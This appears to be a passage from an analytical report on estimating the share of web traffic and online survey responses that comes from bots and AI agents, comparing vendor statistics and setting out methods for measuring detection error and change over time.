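The best-known figure comes from Cloudflare, which attributed 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026 to bots, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*. The figure covers every kind of bot, including the programs that search engines have used for decades to index pages. It leaves out apps, streaming and email, as VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* points out.

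Even the AI part of this traffic comes mostly from crawlers, which do not act for a particular user. In *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report*, HUMAN Security (2026) divides the AI traffic on its customers' sites in 2025 into three kinds. Training crawlers, which copy pages in bulk to train models, made up 67.5%. Scrapers, which fetch current information such as prices for chatbots and AI search, made up 31.9%. That leaves about 0.6% for agents, which navigate pages, fill in forms and buy things. By December, their share had reached 1.7%.

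That 1.7% is a share of AI traffic, which is easy to confuse with a share of all traffic. In MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*, HUMAN's Solomon says agents made up about 2% of the online traffic the company observed. If AI made up a tenth of all traffic, 1.7% of AI traffic would be 0.17% of all traffic.

The data company 51Degrees analysed more than three billion website visits in the year to May 2026. Benjamin (2026), in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, reports that AI companies' bots accounted for 13% of sessions, up from 8% a year earlier. Amazon's crawler had the largest share, at 4.1%. The analysis excludes Google's search bot, which also collects pages for AI, and it may count disguised scrapers as people.

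DataDome, which sells bot protection, reports that "AI agents" made 1.25% of requests to its customers' sites between July 2025 and June 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). This category evidently includes crawlers, because DataDome includes them in its total of 52.7 billion AI requests. If those 52.7 billion requests are the 1.25%, the sites received about 350 billion requests of all kinds a month. Agentic browsers, which an AI model operates for a user, made 58.2 million requests in September 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*), or about one in 6,000 (0.02%) of that monthly figure.

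Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* sorts visits to more than 5,000 websites by type of bot. Bots make 35% of visits, and 28% of bot visits are related to AI. Agents that use a real browser are not among the most active types, the smallest of which accounts for 0.2% of bot visits. Recognised agents therefore make up less than 0.1% of all visits.

The only count of visitors comes from *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026), written by the maker of the detection service Telltale Bot. It reports that 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors in the 30 days ending in late November were agents browsing for a person, and another 44% were bots. The service counts only visitors whose browser runs JavaScript, which excludes simple crawlers.

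| Company | Unit | All bots | AI-related | Agents acting for a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Requests for web pages | 57.5% | – | – |
| DataDome | Requests on customers' sites | 27% | 1.25% | 0.02% |
| 51Degrees | Sessions | – | 13% | – |
| Known Agents | Visits | 35% | 10% | Under 0.1% |
| Telltale Bot | Visitors running JavaScript | 44% | – | 0.2% |

The companies disagree about bots and AI traffic partly because they count different things. Also, about 60% of DataDome's customers use another service that filters out some bots before DataDome sees the traffic, so the company calls its estimate of the automated share a conservative lower bound.

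Their customers also differ. OpenAI's bots accounted for about 69% of the AI traffic in HUMAN's data for 2025 and 34.6% of the AI crawler traffic in DataDome's. In 51Degrees' data, they accounted for 0.09% of all sessions, which is less than 1% of the AI sessions. Different units are unlikely to explain such a large gap, so at least two of these samples must be unrepresentative of the web.

All three figures for agents are well below 1%, but they depend on what the companies can recognise. Packer's 0.2% is about 20,000 visitors, so chance variation hardly matters. However, a false-positive rate of 0.2% would produce the same number with no agents, and Packer gives no error rates. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which bot-detection systems misclassified 7% to 15% of real traffic.

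Packer checked the result against Microsoft Clarity, an analytics service that found 5.2 million agent sessions across 230,511 projects, or about 23 each. If a typical project had 10,000 sessions a month, agents would account for about 0.2% of them; with 50,000 sessions, the share would be 0.05%. Those monthly totals are guesses, and Clarity recognised only agents from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The comparison makes it less likely that Telltale Bot greatly overcounts the agents it can recognise, but it doesn't show how many agents both services miss. Packer is also unlikely to have exaggerated deliberately, because a low figure is unwelcome to someone who sells agent detection.

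### Fast growth from a low base

Growth figures can make agents seem much more common than they are. HUMAN's most quoted statistic is that agent traffic grew 7,851% in a year, or about 80-fold, but that growth was from a very small base. Companies can also disagree about whether agent traffic is rising or falling. Akamai, which also delivers and protects websites, recorded a fall in agent traffic around December 2025 while other AI traffic rose. HUMAN recorded steep growth in agent traffic in the same months.

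The evidence for growth in autumn 2026 is much stronger. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent with its own browser, on 8 September. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the sites HUMAN protects received 2.6 times as many agent requests in October as in September, and about eight times as many as in August. Muse's share rose from about 40% in September to 59% in October, which implies that requests from all other agents grew by nearly 80%.

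DataDome found a similar rise a month earlier. Requests from agentic browsers increased from 12.5 million in August to 58.2 million in September, or 38.7 million excluding Muse. Arkose Labs, another security company, saw Muse sessions grow more than 30-fold in September, while other agents' activity was broadly flat (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). Arkose's data come from logins, registrations and checkouts, where agents may behave differently than they do elsewhere.

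The mix of agents changed even faster than their number. Perplexity's Comet accounted for 47% of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security saw in May 2026 and 3.6% in October. By October, researchers would have known almost nothing about the sensitivity of a check they had validated mainly on Comet in May.

### Visitors that websites let through

In June 2026, DataDome also sent ten types of test bot to the homepages of 21,491 popular sites in 15 industries. Only 2.4% of the sites stopped every type, while 65.3% let all ten through without a block or a challenge. If a site that let all ten through counted only the bots it blocked, it would have recorded none of them.

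The test measures whether sites block bots, but a site may recognize a bot, record it and let it in. Some sites also protect their login pages more carefully than their homepages. DataDome, which chose the test bots, sells bot protection. Still, the result shows that a low count of blocked visitors is poor evidence that a site has few automated visitors.

Some agents can be detected only by looking at their combined traffic. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an agent that posed as an ordinary desktop browser on a telephone company's sites, where it logged in, reviewed bills and added devices to shopping carts. Its traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000 within three weeks. The security company Cequence detected it through a browser update. The telephone company's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version,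 but 98% of the agent's traffic switched within about 48 hours, as if one operator had updated all the browsers at once.

One could also use an update like this to estimate agents' share of a site's visitors, with the mixture formula from the analysis of word frequencies. Suppose 20% of people and 98% of agents normally have a new version after two days. If 22% of the site's visitors have it, agents make up about (22 − 20) / (98 − 20), or 2.6%, of visitors. The method needs an accurate human baseline, and it misses agents that run in their users' browsers, because these agents get the new version when their users do.

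### Bots on social networks

Such estimates have a longer history on social networks, where they raise the same problems of definition. According to *The Art of Social Bots* (Latah, 2019), Twitter reported in 2014 that about 8.5% of its users were bots. For years it also maintained that fewer than 5% of its daily users were false or spam accounts. Both figures could be true, because an automated weather account is a bot but not spam, and a person can run a fake account by hand.

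In 2017, Varol and colleagues estimated that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots, using software that scored each account's behaviour. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser later showed that such software can label many real people as bots. These errors can change the estimate substantially. If a detector caught 80% of bots and wrongly flagged 5% of people, flagging 9% of accounts would mean that 5.3% were bots, and flagging 15% would mean that 13.3% were.

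These estimates mostly concern scripted bots, so they cannot be used as a baseline for accounts run by language models. A detector that looks for repetitive posts may miss an account that writes something new each time, so the detector's sensitivity would have to be measured again for such accounts. Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents are a recent count of language-model accounts. But Moltbook is a forum that invites agents to join, so the share of its accounts that are agents cannot be applied to networks built for people.

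### Agents that identify themselves

Some agents identify themselves to a website, usually in the text that a browser sends to name itself. The site can then count them without a behavioural check. If it also verifies the name, for example by checking that the request came from one of the AI company's internet addresses, the count is a sound lower limit on the number of agents using the site.

That limit may be far below the true number. Of the sessions that Arkose classified as legitimate agents between July and September 2026, 97.7% carried no verified disclosure of identity, so a count of verified agents would have included only the other 2.3%. Muse, for example, appears to websites as a Chrome browser. The agents that Arkose failed to recognise probably disclosed their identity even less often.

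Without verification, the count can also be too high. In one week in October, a program using the name of a popular consumer agent made 414,210 visits to an online marketplace, where it tried stolen passwords. Pogorelec reports that this was about one and a half times the number of genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week. Counting visits by agent name alone would therefore have given about two and a half times the true number. DataDome's *State of Bot & Agent Security Report, 2026* (2026) describes a 45% rise in the spoofing of AI agents between February and July.

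Counts of self-identified agents leave out the agents that matter most in surveys, because an agent that announced itself would probably not be paid. They also leave out many agents that run on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. eWeek's *Bots Now Outnumber Humans Online as Chrome Becomes Their Top Disguise* notes that modified or self-hosted models can avoid declaring themselves. Trends in these counts can also mislead, because the count would jump if Meta started making Muse identify itself, even if no new agents were deployed.

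### Usage figures from AI companies

AI companies know how many customers use their agents, whether or not websites recognise those agents. On 21 October 2026, Meta said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse, and that about a quarter of them used it on any given day. That is roughly 2.5 million daily users of one product within seven weeks of its launch. This is the best evidence here that consumer agents are already widely used, although Meta has an interest in presenting Muse as a success.

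The figure does not show what the agents did. People complete about 5 billion online surveys a year, or 14 million a day. If 1% of Muse's daily users used it to complete one survey a day, Muse would account for about 0.2% of online surveys. If 10% did, the share would be about 2%, and a few users with many accounts could raise it further. Muse runs in a cloud browser, so Meta could probably narrow this range by publishing how many Muse sessions reach survey platforms.

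Adding company figures together would count many people more than once, because they use several products. The figures also omit agents that outsiders build. An operator who connects a paid commercial model to a separate browser tool may appear in the provider's records only as a customer buying text. If the operator runs an open-weight model privately, no provider has a record. The three open configurations in Rilla's survey ran this way, on the researchers' own computer. Download counts would not show how many such agents are running, since one copy of a model can run thousands of agents or none.

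An operator who wants to hide has good reason to choose a private model, so usage figures are more complete for ordinary consumers than for organised fraud.

### Measuring change over time

A monitoring programme could at least show whether agents are becoming more common in a population that matters. Researchers would first define that population precisely, for example as all accounts that submitted a response to at least one study on six named platforms during a given month. They would then draw a random sample from each platform's list of accounts, rather than accept whoever arrives first. To estimate the share of submissions that come from agents, they would sample from a list of submissions instead.

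Every wave would use a fixed core of checks, with the same questions, software and thresholds. New checks would run alongside the core, because the old ones will gradually miss more agents. The researchers would remeasure the error rates in each wave, using verified people from the same population and seeded agents that include the latest products. Validating once a year would not be often enough, since Comet lost most of its share of agent traffic in five months. After each wave, the researchers would publish the error rates, the flagged share for each check and any changes in method.

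In this invented example, a programme samples 10,000 participants in each of two waves. In the first wave, the core checks catch 30% of agents. For the second, the researchers add another check, and together the checks catch 79%. The false-positive rate is 1% in both waves.

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the sample | 500 | 500 |
| Agents flagged | 150 | 395 |
| People flagged | 95 | 95 |
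| Flagged share | 2.45% | 4.90% |

The flagged share has doubled, but the prevalence is still 5%. Correcting each wave with its own error rates recovers this figure, since (2.45 − 1) / (30 − 1) and (4.90 − 1) / (79 − 1) both equal 5%. If the researchers used the first wave's sensitivity for the second wave, they would estimate a prevalence of 13.4% and report that the number of agents had nearly tripled.

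When the false-positive rate f stays the same, the change in the flagged share p has two parts:

p₂ − p₁ = (s₁ − f)(π₂ − π₁) + (s₂ − s₁)π₂

The first part comes from growth in prevalence π and the second from improvement in sensitivity s. In the example, the first part is zero and the second is 0.49 × 5%, or 2.45 percentage points, which is the whole increase. If the number of agents had doubled and the checks had not improved, the flagged share would have risen only to 3.9%.

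The core checks provide a simple test, because on their own they would flag 245 participants in both waves. But this doesn't prove that the number of agents stayed the same. If it had doubled to 1,000 and the agents had learned to evade the core checks, so that only 15.5% were caught, the checks would still flag 245 participants. The researchers can distinguish the two cases only by measuring the core checks' sensitivity again.

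They should also store the first wave's recordings of typing, mouse movement and browser details, with participants' consent, so that they can apply new checks to the old data. If a new check flags as many participants in the first wave as in the second, the apparent growth came from better detection. They cannot apply a new survey question to old data, so they should run it for at least one wave alongside any question it will replace.

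DataDome's website test lacked such an overlap, so its 2025 and 2026 results are not directly comparable. The share of sites that stopped every test bot fell from 2.8% to 2.4%, but DataDome had added more advanced bots and spoofed AI agents to the test, which could lower the share even if no site had weakened its protection. The sample of sites also grew by about a quarter. DataDome could have produced a comparable figure by running the 2025 bots on the same sites in both years.

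Even a well-run programme may miss small changes. If the researchers in the example used 200 seeded agents and 2,000 known humans in each wave, the 95% interval for the change in prevalence would be about 2.2 percentage points either way. Most of that uncertainty comes from the first wave, when the checks caught only 30% of agents. If the researchers could apply the new check to the stored recordings, including those of the first wave's seeded agents and known humans, the interval would narrow to about 1.2 points either way.
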